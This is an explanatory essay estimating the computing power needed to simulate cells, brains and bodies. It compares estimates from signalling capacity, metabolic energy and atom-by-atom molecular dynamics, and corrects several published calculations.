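At 10 bits per second, a record of everything a person chose to do in a century would take up about 4 gigabytes. Simulating that person, or a cell that receives 7 bits an hour, could still take a lot of computing power, because working out an answer can be much harder than storing it. For example, suppose a 300-digit number is the product of two large primes. Whether the smaller prime ends in 1 is a single bit of information, but finding it means factoring the number, which would take ordinary processors thousands of years of combined running time.

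Image recognition is a more typical case. AlexNet, an early neural network for this task, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, so it extracts 10 bits from an image of 1.2 million bits. It uses 650,000 artificial neurons and roughly 1.4 × 10^9 FLOP per image, or 140 million FLOP per bit of output. A cable, by contrast, can carry billions of bits per second without computing anything. Channel capacity therefore doesn't limit how much computing power a simulation may need.

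Cells also compute outputs that contain much less information than their inputs. *Information processing in the NF-κB pathway* gives the example of a cell combining many kinds of information to produce a one-bit outcome, survival or self-destruction. *Computation capacities of a broad class of signaling networks are higher than their communication capacities* shows mathematically that a network's capacity to compute exceeds its capacity to communicate whenever several different inputs produce the same output. For example, a gene might switch on only when two hormones are both present. If the gene is off, nobody can tell from it which of the other three combinations occurred, but the cell has still computed whether both hormones were there.

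### How much of a cell's interior reaches its neighbours

The capacity measurements limit how much information one cell can receive from another. A pathway that carries 7 bits per hour can distinguish about 2^7, or 128, different messages in an hour. A detailed model of the sending cell might store 160 million bytes, and almost none of that detail can reach the neighbouring cells. If a much simpler model sent the same messages at the same times, the neighbours would behave as before. This is the best argument for surrogate models, which are fitted to reproduce the outputs of detailed models with less computing. It does not show how to find such a model or how much computing it would need, because the messages may be hard to compute.

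Even 100 independent pathways at 10 bits per hour each would together carry only 0.3 bits per second. Neurons are the exception. One cortical neuron transmits 10 bits per second, about 5,000 times as much as the ERK pathway, so there is less room to simplify it. Cells also affect each other by pushing, pulling and using up nutrients, which these experiments did not measure.

A stronger reply is that a cell's chemical state holds a memory of its past, which changes how the cell responds to the next signal. Kramar and colleagues cite a study in which ERK alone carried no more than 0.7 bits about a growth factor, but several signals combined with the cell's state carried 2.3 bits. *The ability to sense the environment is heterogeneously distributed in cell populations* treats each cell as a channel that depends on its state, and confirms for one growth-factor pathway that particular state variables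 determine how well a cell senses its surroundings. A surrogate would therefore need some internal memory, with different settings for each cell.

Some internal details also take years to affect neighbouring cells. A change to one of the 6 billion base pairs in a cell's DNA may not alter the signals the cell sends until it begins to divide out of control. A surrogate fitted only to the cell's ordinary signals would miss the change.

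## Estimates from energy use and chemical reactions

Counts of bases, amino acids or signals each cover only one of a cell's activities. Energy use covers everything that a cell has to drive forward, so several researchers have estimated a cell's operations per second with a single division:

> operations per second = power the cell uses (watts) ÷ energy per operation (joules)

A resting adult uses roughly 100 watts. The energy per operation is harder to estimate because it depends on what counts as an operation. Dividing the power by the energy of a typical chemical reaction gives a rough number of reactions per second. Dividing it by the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit gives an upper limit on bit erasures per second, and cells may operate far below that limit.

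### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to

> 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3 × 10^-21 joules

Erasing a bit means resetting a memory that could hold either 0 or 1 to a fixed value, such as 0. This reduces the memory's possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, which they do by absorbing heat. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), notes published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jess Riedel describes this principle as almost a restatement of what temperature means. Temperature determines how much energy it takes to move a unit of entropy into the surroundings.

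The limit applies only to steps that lose information. Flipping a bit loses none, because a second flip restores the original value. A gene that switches on only when two hormones are both present loses information. If all four combinations of present and absent are equally likely, the inputs hold 2 bits and the output holds 0.81 bits. The step therefore discards 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.5 × 10^-21 joules of heat if nothing else in the cell keeps a record of the inputs.

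The same limit gives the minimum power needed for a particular task. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* applies it to copying a genome. For *E. coli*, which has to place 4.6 million letters of four kinds in 2,400 seconds, the minimum is 1.1 × 10^-17 watts. The growing bacterium uses about 13,000 times as much power.

### Ten million reactions per second

Rahul Sarpeshkar, an electrical engineer who designs low-power chips, divided by the energy of a real reaction. Sarpeshkar (2010), in *Cytomorphic electronics*, estimates that an average human cell performs about 10^7 operations per second that use ATP. Each ATP molecule provides about 20 kT, or 8 × 10^-20 joules:

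> 10^7 operations per second × 8 × 10^-20 joules = 8 × 10^-13 watts, or 0.8 picowatts

He multiplies this by 100 trillion cells to get 80 watts, which is close to a person's resting power. The body would then perform 10^21 ATP-driven operations per second.

The match with 80 watts depends on an outdated cell count. At 0.8 picowatts each, 36 trillion cells would use only 29 watts. The total for the body is more reliable than the figure per cell, because dividing 80 watts by the energy of one ATP gives 10^21 operations per second regardless of the cell count. Spread over 36 trillion cells, that is 2.8 × 10^7 per second in each cell. Red blood cells use very little energy, so nearly all the operations occur in the 7 trillion nucleated cells, at about 1.4 × 10^8 per second in each. The total of 10^21 is itself probably about twice too high, because roughly half the energy in food turns into heat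 before it reaches ATP.

Building proteins accounts for about 8% of Sarpeshkar's total, since the body adds 1.9 × 10^19 amino acids per second and uses four ATP for each. Much of the rest goes to pumping ions across membranes, contracting muscles and making other molecules. His method counts each ATP as one operation, whether it helps to build a protein or moves three sodium ions out of the cell, so a muscle's estimated computing power rises when a person climbs stairs. MIT News reported from his work that a cell is about 10,000 times as energy-efficient as a transistor, a comparison that makes sense only if pumping a few ions is equivalent to switching a transistor.

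### Half a billion bits per second

In *Metabolic limits on classical information processing by biological cells*, Fields and Levin (2021) divide a cell's energy use by the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Their average human cell uses 1.5 picowatts, enough to erase 0.5 gigabits (5 × 10^8 bits) per second. For the cerebellum and the cerebral cortex, they divide the energy use of the whole region, including its supporting cells, by its number of neurons. This gives 14 gigabits per second for a cerebellar neuron and 250 gigabits per second for a cortical one.

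They do not give a total for the body, but multiplying their average cell by the cell count yields

> 5 × 10^8 bits per second × 3.6 × 10^13 cells = 1.8 × 10^22 bits per second

This corresponds to 54 watts, so a body using 100 watts could erase about 3 × 10^22 bits per second.

For the same power, this method gives about 30 times as many operations as Sarpeshkar's. *Omnipresent Maxwell's demons orchestrate information management in living cells* explains the ratio by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, which is 3% of the energy of an ATP molecule. But a cell cannot use a fraction of an ATP molecule. A reaction that uses a whole one to erase a single bit wastes the other 97%, so the true number of erasures must be well below the method's upper limit.

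### Can cells afford classical states?

Fields and Levin used their figures to argue that most of a cell's interior must process information quantum mechanically. In quantum theory, a molecule can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. Contact with the surroundings normally destroys the superposition and leaves the molecule in one definite, or classical, state, a process called decoherence. According to standard formulas, decoherence takes about 6 × 10^-19 seconds for the position of a protein in water, to within a nanometre, and around a femtosecond for the angles of its side chains.

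The argument assumes that a cell must use energy equal to the Landauer limit for every bit of its classical state each time the state updates, even for bits that don't change. Fields and Levin allow 1,000 bits for the shape of each protein, or 2 × 10^12 bits for the 2 billion proteins in a human cell, and another 8 × 10^10 bits for the proteins' positions. They then multiply the two totals to get 1.6 × 10^23 bits. At 5 × 10^8 bits per second, the cell could update this state once every 10 million years. They conclude that classical states exist only at or near membranes, and that the interior evolves as a coherent quantum system, which takes no energy. They also predict that two daughter cells may stay entangled after division, so measurements on the pair could show correlations stronger than classical physics allows, but they knew of no experiment that had looked for this.

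The multiplication is a mistake. When two parts of a system are independent, their numbers of possible states multiply, but their bits add. A 10-bit memory has 1,024 states and a 3-bit memory has 8. Together they have 8,192 states, which is 13 bits, not 30. The human cell's protein state therefore takes 2.08 × 10^12 bits, and the time the cell needs to pay for one update changes drastically:

| Cell | Power (picowatts) | Bits per second | Time per update, bits multiplied | Time per update, bits added |
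|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteobacterium | 0.02 | 6.7 × 10^6 | 450 years | 7 minutes |
| Amoeba | 10,000 | 3.3 × 10^12 | 200 million years | 5 minutes |
| Average human cell | 1.5 | 5 × 10^8 | 10 million years | 70 minutes |
| Cerebellar neuron | 42 | 1.4 × 10^10 | 360,000 years | 2.5 minutes |
| Cortical neuron | 750 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 21,000 years | 8 seconds |

At one update per second, a cortical neuron's power is now too low by a factor of about 8, instead of 7 × 10^11, and an average human cell's by about 4,200, instead of 3 × 10^14. Describing each protein in less detail would narrow the gap further. Fields and Levin say that limiting each side chain to three positions would cut the 1,000 bits per protein to 10. However, the correct figure for 333 side chains is 333 × log2 3, or about 530 bits, which would roughly halve the shortfalls.

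Even with the bits added, cells would have far too little energy to update classical states at the speed of molecular motion if each update required energy. At one update per femtosecond, the shortfall would still be at least 10^15 times the figures just given. But cells do not have to supply energy for thermal motion. The minimum energy required depends on the drop in entropy, as the physicist David Wolpert explains in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). When water molecules knock a protein from one shape into another, the protein gains energy about as often as it loses it. The range of shapes it might have stays the same, so its entropy does not drop and the minimum energy required is zero.

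The molecules in a glass of water constantly change position and orientation, and the standard formulas give them classical states too, yet the glass has no power supply. The same is true of proteins in a test tube without ATP. By Fields and Levin's accounting, the test tube would either need enormous power or have to be a quantum computer. A living cell does use energy to keep some molecules away from equilibrium, for example when it pumps ions or refolds damaged proteins, but only for the changes its metabolism makes.

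Their example from ordinary computing has the same flaw. They calculate that a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory and a 2.3 gigahertz clock needs at least 1.7 watts, assuming that it rewrites its whole memory at every tick. That would be 7 × 10^19 bytes per second, about nine million times the memory traffic of an AI chip that reads 8 terabytes per second. A real computer leaves almost all of its memory unchanged from one tick to the next.

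Their objection to the decoherence formulas is stronger, because the formulas treat collisions as independent even though water forms ordered layers around proteins. This is a reason to distrust the exact decoherence times, but not evidence that coherence survives throughout a cell. No published reply seems to check their calculation, and *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness* repeats the claim that organisms use no energy for quantum computation.

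An energy argument can also count against quantum effects. *How many labels can a biological oscillator carry?* (2026) examines a different proposal, in which about 10^11 molecules in brain tissue share a coherent state. Sustaining that state in a column of 100 neurons would take at least 5.5 milliwatts, but the column receives at most 63 nanowatts, nearly 90,000 times too little. This doesn't directly refute Fields and Levin, since their coherent states supposedly need no energy supply.

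### Chemical bonds as operations

Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, count a much wider range of chemical events than Sarpeshkar. They define a "bio-op" as an elementary molecular change with a biological function, such as the forming or breaking of a chemical bond, weak or strong, the absorption of a photon in photosynthesis, or the release of a neurotransmitter (a molecule that carries signals between neurons).

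For a human they start from 100 watts, assume that 1 to 10% of it goes directly into bio-ops, and allow 0.1 to 1 electronvolt for each (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). They report 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops per second, but their inputs give less:

> 1 watt ÷ 1.6 × 10^-19 joules = 6 × 10^18 bio-ops per second
>
> 10 watts ÷ 1.6 × 10^-20 joules = 6 × 10^20 bio-ops per second

The published range fits the full 100 watts, so they seem to have left out the 1 to 10%.

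For the brain, they instead multiply 10^11 neurons by 10 firings per second, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules per synapse, which gives 10^19 bio-ops per second. They conclude that the brain performs at most a few percent of the body's bio-ops. With the recalculated range, the brain's share could be between 2% and over 100%, so the inputs at the low end of that range cannot all be right. The comparison is also uneven, because it includes all chemistry for the body but only neurotransmitters for the brain. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so applying the energy method to both would give it about 20% of the bio-ops.

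Thermal motion also complicates dividing by the energy of a bond. Hydrogen bonds, the weak bonds that hold water molecules to one another and the two strands of DNA together, often break and re-form through heat alone. An adult body contains about 42 litres of water, or 1.4 × 10^27 molecules, which exchange hydrogen bonds within picoseconds. This breaks more than 10^38 bonds per second without using metabolic energy. Lloyd and Reilly exclude changes without a biological function, but a protein folds and works partly through such bonds. If changes in those bonds count, the body's power does not limit the number of bio-ops.

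They describe the human total as similar to that of all the world's electronic computers, which they estimate at 10^20 to 10^22 operations per second. AI chips alone have now reached about 10^23. The comparison was never very informative, because it equates one broken bond with one processor operation, even though multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes more than a thousand transistors.

### The dispute over light in protein fibres

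Lloyd and Reilly wrote their paper after trying to verify a far larger estimate. Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, concentrates on tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light. Large networks of tryptophan in a cell's protein fibres can share a single photon and re-emit it much faster than one tryptophan could, an effect that physicists call superradiance. Kurian's group found signs of it in the fluorescence of such fibres at room temperature. He treats the speed of re-emission as a computing speed, at most 10^13 operations per second for each fibre bundle, and assumes 100 of them per cell:

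> 10^13 operations per second × 100 fibres = 10^15 operations per cell per second

His figures imply about 5 × 10^26 cells in all plants, animals, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. He rounds their total to 10^41 operations per second. Lloyd and Reilly get 10^33 to 10^35 for all life, from the 10^14 to 10^15 watts that photosynthesis captures. In an older estimate cited in *Life's Energy and Information*, Gorshkov also divides the energy of photosynthesis, but by about kT per bit, and gets 10^35 bits per second.

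The larger estimate, 10^41 operations per second, implies implausibly high energy use if every operation needs a new ultraviolet photon. Each photon carries 4.4 electronvolts, or 7 × 10^-19 joules, so the total would be 7 × 10^22 watts, about 400,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A single cell would need 0.7 milliwatts, nearly 500 million times Fields and Levin's figure for the average human cell.

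Kurian calculates that a brain working at the maximum rate could give off up to 10^5 watts from correcting errors alone, about 5,000 times its actual power. He considers a third of the maximum rate physically sustainable, because the brain would then take longer than most human lifetimes to give off 0.1% of its rest-mass energy, the energy equivalent of its mass (E = mc²). But brains run on sugar and cannot use their own mass as fuel.

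Kurian presents 10^41 as a maximum, not as what life actually does. He relies on the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which limits how fast a physical system can pass from one distinguishable state to another, given the energy it contains. The theorem does not require the system to use up that energy. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* (Bormashenko, 2024) treats this limit as separate from Landauer's. A system that loses no information could in principle perform many operations with the same energy. Fluorescence does not reuse energy this way, because the photon leaves and the fibre needs another.

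This kind of maximum can be very loose. *Morphological computational capacity of Physarum polycephalum* (Bajpai, Lucas-DeMott and colleagues, including Kurian and Levin, 2025) applies the theorem to a slime mould, a single cell that can spread over many square centimetres, and obtains up to 10^33 operations in 24 hours. If each operation erased a bit, the slime mould would need 35 megawatts. The paper's benchmark for what the slime mould demonstrably computes is about 6 million operations a day, based on its ability to find short routes between eight cities. Even that may be too high, because it counts most of the steps in a brute-force search through all 40,320 routes, and a simpler method can find a good route in far fewer steps.

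Kurian estimates that life has performed 10^40 operations over its whole history in one calculation and 10^60 in another, while Lloyd and Reilly estimate 10^50 to 10^52. Part of the dispute comes from Lloyd and Reilly misreading Kurian's paper. They attribute his 10^40 to light in protein fibres and his 10^60 to the assumption that organisms compute with their entire mass-energy. In his paper, the 10^40 comes from neurons firing and the 10^60 from the fibres, and he uses mass-energy only for the universe. The main disagreement is whether a protein fibre emitting a photon counts as computing. Nobody has shown that cells use these emissions to process information, or that enough ultraviolet light is available inside them.

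The estimates based on metabolism differ mainly because their authors divide similar amounts of power by different energies:

| What the estimate counts | Joules per operation | Per cell per second | Human body per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATP-driven operations (Sarpeshkar) | 8 × 10^-20 | 10^7 | 10^21 |
| Bits erased at the Landauer limit (Fields and Levin) | 3 × 10^-21 | 5 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^22 |
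| Bio-ops, as published (Lloyd and Reilly) | 10^-20 to 10^-19 | 3 × 10^6 to 3 × 10^8 | 10^20 to 10^22 |
| Bio-ops, recalculated from their inputs | 10^-20 to 10^-19 | 2 × 10^5 to 2 × 10^7 | 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 |
| Photon emissions, maximum (Kurian) | 7 × 10^-19 | 10^15 | 7 × 10^27 (nucleated cells only) |

### Does a cell's energy limit the cost of simulating it?

If a cell can erase at most 5 × 10^8 bits per second, and one FLOP is enough to reproduce whatever the cell does for each bit it erases, then a computer can imitate the cell with at most 5 × 10^8 FLOP/s. A whole body would then need at most 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, about the capacity of 10 million H100 chips at 8-bit precision. Both figures depend on the second assumption, which does not follow from the first.

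Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put the same argument about the brain to several scientists. Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain needs more than one FLOP per erased bit. Useful computation in an organism mostly consists of throwing information away. For example, trillions of photons bounce off an approaching rock and into the eye, and the brain has to reduce this information to a decision to dodge left or right.

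Stephen Larson, a co-founder of the OpenWorm project to simulate *C. elegans*, objects in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* (2020) that some of the brain's processing may not erase bits. The Landauer limit would then not restrict that processing, so any cap on FLOP/s derived from the limit would not apply to it either. The same objection applies to other cells.

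A reversible computer uses only steps that it can undo, so in principle it can carry out long calculations with almost no erasures. For this reason the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), rejects a strict upper bound based on erasure alone. Wolpert objects that reusing the machine means clearing its stored steps and old input, which cancels the savings. Riedel disagrees, because a reversible computer can undo its intermediate steps, which take up far more memory than the input and output in most interesting calculations.

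Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, suggests in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020) that cells might do this through chemical reactions close to equilibrium, which might do something useful using less than kT of energy each. He has no evidence that these reactions matter, and he points out that most signalling in biology wastes a great deal of energy. Larson's objection therefore refutes the claim of a strict limit, but it gives little reason to expect that real cells exceed it.

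Christiano prefers a bound based on ATP. He would bet that the brain needs at least 10 ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. At that ratio, Sarpeshkar's cell would do the equivalent of at most 10^6 FLOP/s. The ratio is his judgement about how efficient evolved machinery is likely to be and doesn't follow from a law of physics.

All of these arguments concern only the computing needed to reproduce what a cell accomplishes, using the best possible program. Imitating how the cell does it could take much more, as Wolpert notes, because biochemistry performs directly some operations that are hard to simulate in silicon. Thermal motion is the clearest example. A protein drifting in a test tube without fuel uses no power, so the energy method gives an estimate of zero operations per second. But a program that follows 50,000 atoms of the protein and the surrounding water in femtosecond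 steps must make 5 × 10^19 atom updates per simulated second.

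## The cost of simulating a cell atom by atom

Molecular dynamics simulates the motion of every atom, or of small groups of atoms, in steps of femtoseconds. Simulating one human cell this way in real time would take about 2.5 × 10^33 FLOP/s, roughly 10^15 times the speed of the fastest supercomputer. The simulated cell would still have no working metabolism, because standard molecular dynamics leaves out chemical reactions.

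### How molecular dynamics works

The program stores a position and a velocity for every atom. At each step it calculates the force on each atom from a force field, a set of formulas in which chemical bonds act roughly like springs and unbonded atoms attract or repel one another. It divides the force by the atom's mass to get the atom's acceleration, then uses that to update the atom's velocity and position for the next step.

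The time step has to be very short because hydrogen atoms vibrate against their neighbours about once every 10 femtoseconds. Most programs hold bonds to hydrogen at a fixed length, which allows a step of 2 femtoseconds. One simulated second then takes 5 × 10^14 steps. Ordinary runs are much shorter. *Is There a Need for a More Precise Description of Biomolecule Interactions* (Bongrand, 2022) describes a typical run in which a protein of about 10,000 atoms, in a box with ten times as much water, moves through several million steps, or a few nanoseconds.

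Every atom exerts some force on every other, so a program that calculated every pair would do four times the work for twice as many atoms. A cell of 10^14 atoms has 5 × 10^27 pairs. But most forces between atoms fade quickly with distance, and programs usually ignore them beyond about 1.2 nanometres. An atom in water has around 700 others within that range, however large the system is, so the work of calculating these forces grows in proportion to the number of atoms. Electrical forces fade more slowly, so programs calculate their long-range part on a grid, which takes work that grows slightly faster than the number of atoms.

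At about 50 FLOP per pair, computing one atom's interactions with 700 neighbours takes roughly 3.5 × 10^4 FLOP per step. The grid calculation adds to that.

### One human cell for one day

In September 2025 the chemical engineer Andrew White, a co-founder of the research organisation FutureHouse, published an estimate for a human cell at atomic resolution. White (2025) puts the cost at 10^38 FLOP for one simulated day, and expects such a simulation to become possible in 2074 using 200 terawatts of power. The total follows from an atom count, a step of 2 femtoseconds and a cost of 5 × 10^4 FLOP per atom per step. A day contains 4.3 × 10^19 steps, so

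> 10^14 atoms × 4.3 × 10^19 steps × 5 × 10^4 FLOP = 2 × 10^38 FLOP

The estimate of 10^14 atoms per cell is reasonable. A gram of water contains about 10^23 atoms, and cells have nearly the same density as water, so 10^14 atoms weigh a nanogram and fill a cell about 12 micrometres across.

The estimate of 5 × 10^4 FLOP per atom update is close to the rough figure from counting neighbours, and it also fits the speed of real programs. A common test for GPUs is a small plant virus in water, with about a million atoms, which a current data-centre chip can simulate for a few tens of nanoseconds per day. At 30 nanoseconds per day, the chip makes about 1.8 × 10^8 atom updates per second. If each takes 5 × 10^4 FLOP, the chip performs 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s. This is around 14% of an H100's peak for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is plausible for a program that spends much of its time moving data. The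 estimate could be off by a factor of a few, but that matters little for a total of 10^38.

Dividing the total by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives the speed needed for real time:

> 2.2 × 10^38 FLOP ÷ 86,400 seconds = 2.5 × 10^33 FLOP/s

LineShine, the fastest supercomputer, would need about 36 million years to simulate one second of the cell's life. According to Fields and Levin's figures, the cell could erase at most 5 × 10^8 bits in that second, so the simulation would use at least 5 × 10^24 FLOP per bit erased. Nearly all of that computation would go toward simulating thermal motion.

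### Is 2074 realistic?

The date depends on how long the simulation can take. Simulating the day in a year requires 7 × 10^30 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^12 times LineShine's speed. The speed of the top machine would have to double about every 14 months to reach that level by 2074. It doubled about every 27 months between Tianhe-2 in 2013 and LineShine in 2026, and at that pace the date would be around 2120.

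The power requirement, 200 terawatts, is about ten times the world's present energy use from all sources. Over a one-year run, it would provide 3 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP. An H100 uses about 10^-11 joules for a 32-bit operation, so the future machine would have to be about 350,000 times as efficient. Its energy per FLOP would still be about 10,000 times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, so no law of physics rules it out.

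The order of the steps is a harder obstacle, because each step starts from the positions the last one produced. Finishing 4.3 × 10^19 steps in a year leaves 0.7 picoseconds for each. Light travels a fifth of a millimetre in that time, and one tick of a 2-gigahertz processor takes about 700 times as long. Adding chips lets a program handle more atoms, but beyond some point it doesn't make the steps any faster. Even Anton, a line of supercomputers built only for molecular dynamics, simulates on the order of 100 microseconds per day, and only for systems that are tiny compared with a cell. At that rate, simulating a day would take more than two million years, even if the machine could hold a whole cell.

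Researchers get around this for single proteins by replacing one long run with many short ones from different starting points, a method that Bongrand mentions. This works for finding which shapes a protein takes and how often. It is much less useful for simulating a day of a cell's life, because each hour depends on the hours before it. Counting FLOP alone therefore underestimates how far off such a simulation is.

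An older forecast reached a similar date by comparing the size of the task with past progress. *The Ferocious Complexity Of The Cell*, an essay from about 2016, says that fifty years of work had increased the reach of molecular dynamics, in atoms and simulated time combined, ten-trillion-fold. Simulating a human sperm cell for eight hours would require a further increase of about a hundred trillion times, which the essay estimates would take at least 50 more years. It estimates at least 100 years for the brain. Its atom counts for the cell and the brain are both about three times too low because it divides mass by the mass of a water molecule, which gives the number of molecules, not atoms. A larger weakness is that it assumes computing will keep improving at its historical rate, although the growth in supercomputer speed has already slowed.

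### Memory

The most explicit estimate of the memory comes from a group that models tumours. Chignola, Del Fabbro and colleagues (2010), in *Computational Challenges of Tumor Spheroid Modeling*, wanted to simulate spheroids, balls of up to a million tumour cells about a millimetre across, and began by asking whether they could do it from the atoms up. They allow three bytes for each of an atom's three coordinates, three bytes for each of its three velocities, and one byte to label its type:

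> (3 × 3) + (3 × 3) + 1 = 19 bytes per atom

A cell with a radius of 5 micrometres has 10^13 to 10^14 atoms, so storing them takes about 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. A million such cells take 10^20 to 10^21 bytes.

Three bytes are slightly too few to store a position along a millimetre in steps of 0.01 nanometres. There are 10^8 such positions, which need 27 bits, and three bytes hold only 24. Real programs use four or eight bytes per number and also store lists of neighbours, so they need several times more memory.

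For a single cell, memory is still a much smaller problem than time. At 19 bytes per atom, White's cell would fit in the memory of about 6,600 AI chips with 288 gigabytes each, and the largest data centres hold far more chips than that. A million-cell spheroid would need more than three billion such chips.

Chignola and colleagues also estimate the computing time. They take one picosecond as the timescale of the fastest motion, that of protons in the hydrogen bonds between water molecules, and count 10^13 such bonds in a cell. Simulating one second of the cell's life then requires at least 10^12 × 10^13 = 10^25 updates. White's inputs give 5 × 10^28 atom updates per simulated second, 5,000 times as many, because the time step is 500 times shorter and the number of atoms is ten times Chignola's number of bonds. Chignola and colleagues acknowledge that their time resolution is poor. They conclude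 that the approach is hopeless for spheroids and instead describe each cell with 25 variables.

### From one cell to a brain and a body

The cost per atom is the same everywhere in the body, at 5 × 10^14 steps times 5 × 10^4 FLOP, or 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP for each simulated second. The computing time for any system is then

> computing time = atoms × simulated seconds × 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP ÷ computer speed in FLOP/s

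Multiplying the figure for White's cell by the body's 36 trillion cells gives 9 × 10^46 FLOP/s. As a check, counting the atoms directly, about 7 × 10^27 in a 70-kilogram body, gives 1.8 × 10^47 FLOP/s, twice as much. Most of the difference comes from material outside the cells, such as blood plasma and bone mineral. Simulating only the cells, which weigh about 45 kilograms in total, would take 1.1 × 10^47 FLOP/s.

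The agreement shows that multiplying the computing power for a typical cell by the number of cells is safer here than in the estimates based on genes or proteins. A red blood cell has no genes to copy, but each of its atoms takes as much computing power to simulate as an atom in a neuron. The total therefore depends only on the organism's mass, whatever its mix of cell types.

| System | Atoms | Bytes, at 19 per atom | FLOP/s for real time |
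|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal bacterium JCVI-syn3A, with surrounding water | 6 × 10^9 | 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^29 |
| Human cell | 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^33 |
| Tumour spheroid of a million cells | 5 × 10^19 | 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^39 |
| Human brain, 1.4 kilograms | 1.4 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 | 3.5 × 10^45 |
| Human body, 70 kilograms | 7 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 1.8 × 10^47 |

*Estimating computational limits on theoretical descriptions of biological cells*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, derives approximate equations for how long it would take to simulate highly simplified cells. It compares molecular dynamics, which follows the motion of atoms, with molecular kinetics, which follows the reactions between molecules. It concludes that a kinetic description of the genetically simplest bacterium may soon be possible, but that neither method will be possible for a multicellular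 system such as the human brain for many decades, and perhaps never, even with quantum computers.

For molecular dynamics, the figures in the table support the pessimistic end of that conclusion. If supercomputers kept doubling in speed every 27 months, they would reach the brain's 3.5 × 10^45 FLOP/s in about 200 years, but the energy supply would probably limit them first. Even if each FLOP erased only one bit, at the Landauer limit, simulating the brain in real time would require 10^25 watts, about 60 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Simulating the body in real time would require more than the Sun's entire output. A reversible computer could in principle use less energy. A slower simulation would need less power, but the same total energy or more.

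### How far practice has got

Most work towards an atomic model of a whole cell concerns JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium only 400 nanometres across that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped down to 493 genes. In *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (2023), Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues built a coarse-grained model of it, in which one bead represents up to four non-hydrogen atoms and their attached hydrogens. Simulations with their force field, Martini, run about a thousand times faster than simulations that follow every atom. The same speedup would reduce the computing needed for White's human cell to about 2 × 10^35 FLOP per day, which is still far out of reach.

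The model contains about 61,000 soluble proteins, 2,200 membrane proteins, 503 ribosomes, the complete chromosome, 1.3 million fat molecules and 1.7 million small molecules. With water and salt included, it has 561 million beads, which represent more than six billion atoms. About 80% of the beads are water, and more than half of that water is outside the cell, in the rest of the simulation box.

Despite the paper's title, Stevens and colleagues had not yet managed to run the model, because GROMACS, the program they used, could not handle so many particles. According to BioExcel's *whole cell model to probe interactions at many distances and timescales*, an account by a team that works on GROMACS, the way the program numbered particles capped a system at about 179 million. Reading a single snapshot could take 20 minutes. Storing positions as 32-bit numbers also made the calculated distances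 between atoms too imprecise in such a large box. The team raised the cap to 1.4 billion particles, made reading and writing ten times faster, and switched to 64-bit numbers for the largest runs. With these changes, a scaled-down version of the minimal cell ran for 100 nanoseconds of simulated time.

In *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, Westendorp, Stevens and colleagues (2026) simulated a version of the cell with half the diameter, and so about an eighth of the volume. Its 87 million beads represent about a billion atoms, and it stayed stable for one nanosecond. They did the same with a partial model of a mitochondrion, the part of a cell that makes most of its ATP. That model has 985 million beads, representing more than ten billion atoms. These runs tested whether the models held together, and a nanosecond is too short to reveal much biology.

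Simulations that follow every atom are smaller still. *Biomolecular interactions modulate macromolecular structure and dynamics* reports one from 2016 of a cube of bacterial cytoplasm, the crowded fluid inside the cell, 100 nanometres wide. It contained 103 million atoms and covered 20 nanoseconds. Longer runs require smaller systems. The review *Recent advances in modeling and simulation of biological phenomena* (Mathur, Miranda and Nunes-Alves, 2026) lists all-atom simulations of human cytoplasm that reached 35 microseconds, but with only 10 to 14 large molecules. Westendorp and colleagues built an all-atom model of about a billion atoms, representing a coronavirus inside a droplet of lung fluid. They could adjust its starting positions but not simulate it, because the grid calculation for the electrical forces needed too much memory.

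We can compare these runs with White's target by multiplying the number of atoms by the simulated time. The bacterial cytoplasm run comes to about 2 atom-seconds, while a human cell simulated for a day would come to 9 × 10^18. Stevens and colleagues expected to simulate 10 to 100 microseconds of the minimal cell in the foreseeable future, but its cell cycle lasts 105 minutes, at least 60 million times as long. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (University of Illinois, 2026) reports that a model that does not follow individual atoms has already covered the whole cycle in six days of computing.

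### What the method omits even at this price

Ordinary molecular dynamics cannot make or break chemical bonds, because the force field fixes at the start which atoms are joined. Simulated enzymes can therefore encounter their substrates but cannot catalyze reactions. ATP does not break down, ribosomes cannot add amino acids to proteins, and the pumps that move ions across the membrane have no energy source. A real cell depends on a constant flow of nutrients and energy, and Stevens and colleagues name the lack of this flow as a major limitation of their model. A simulation of this kind using 10^38 FLOP would reproduce a day of molecular motion without the reactions that keep a cell alive.

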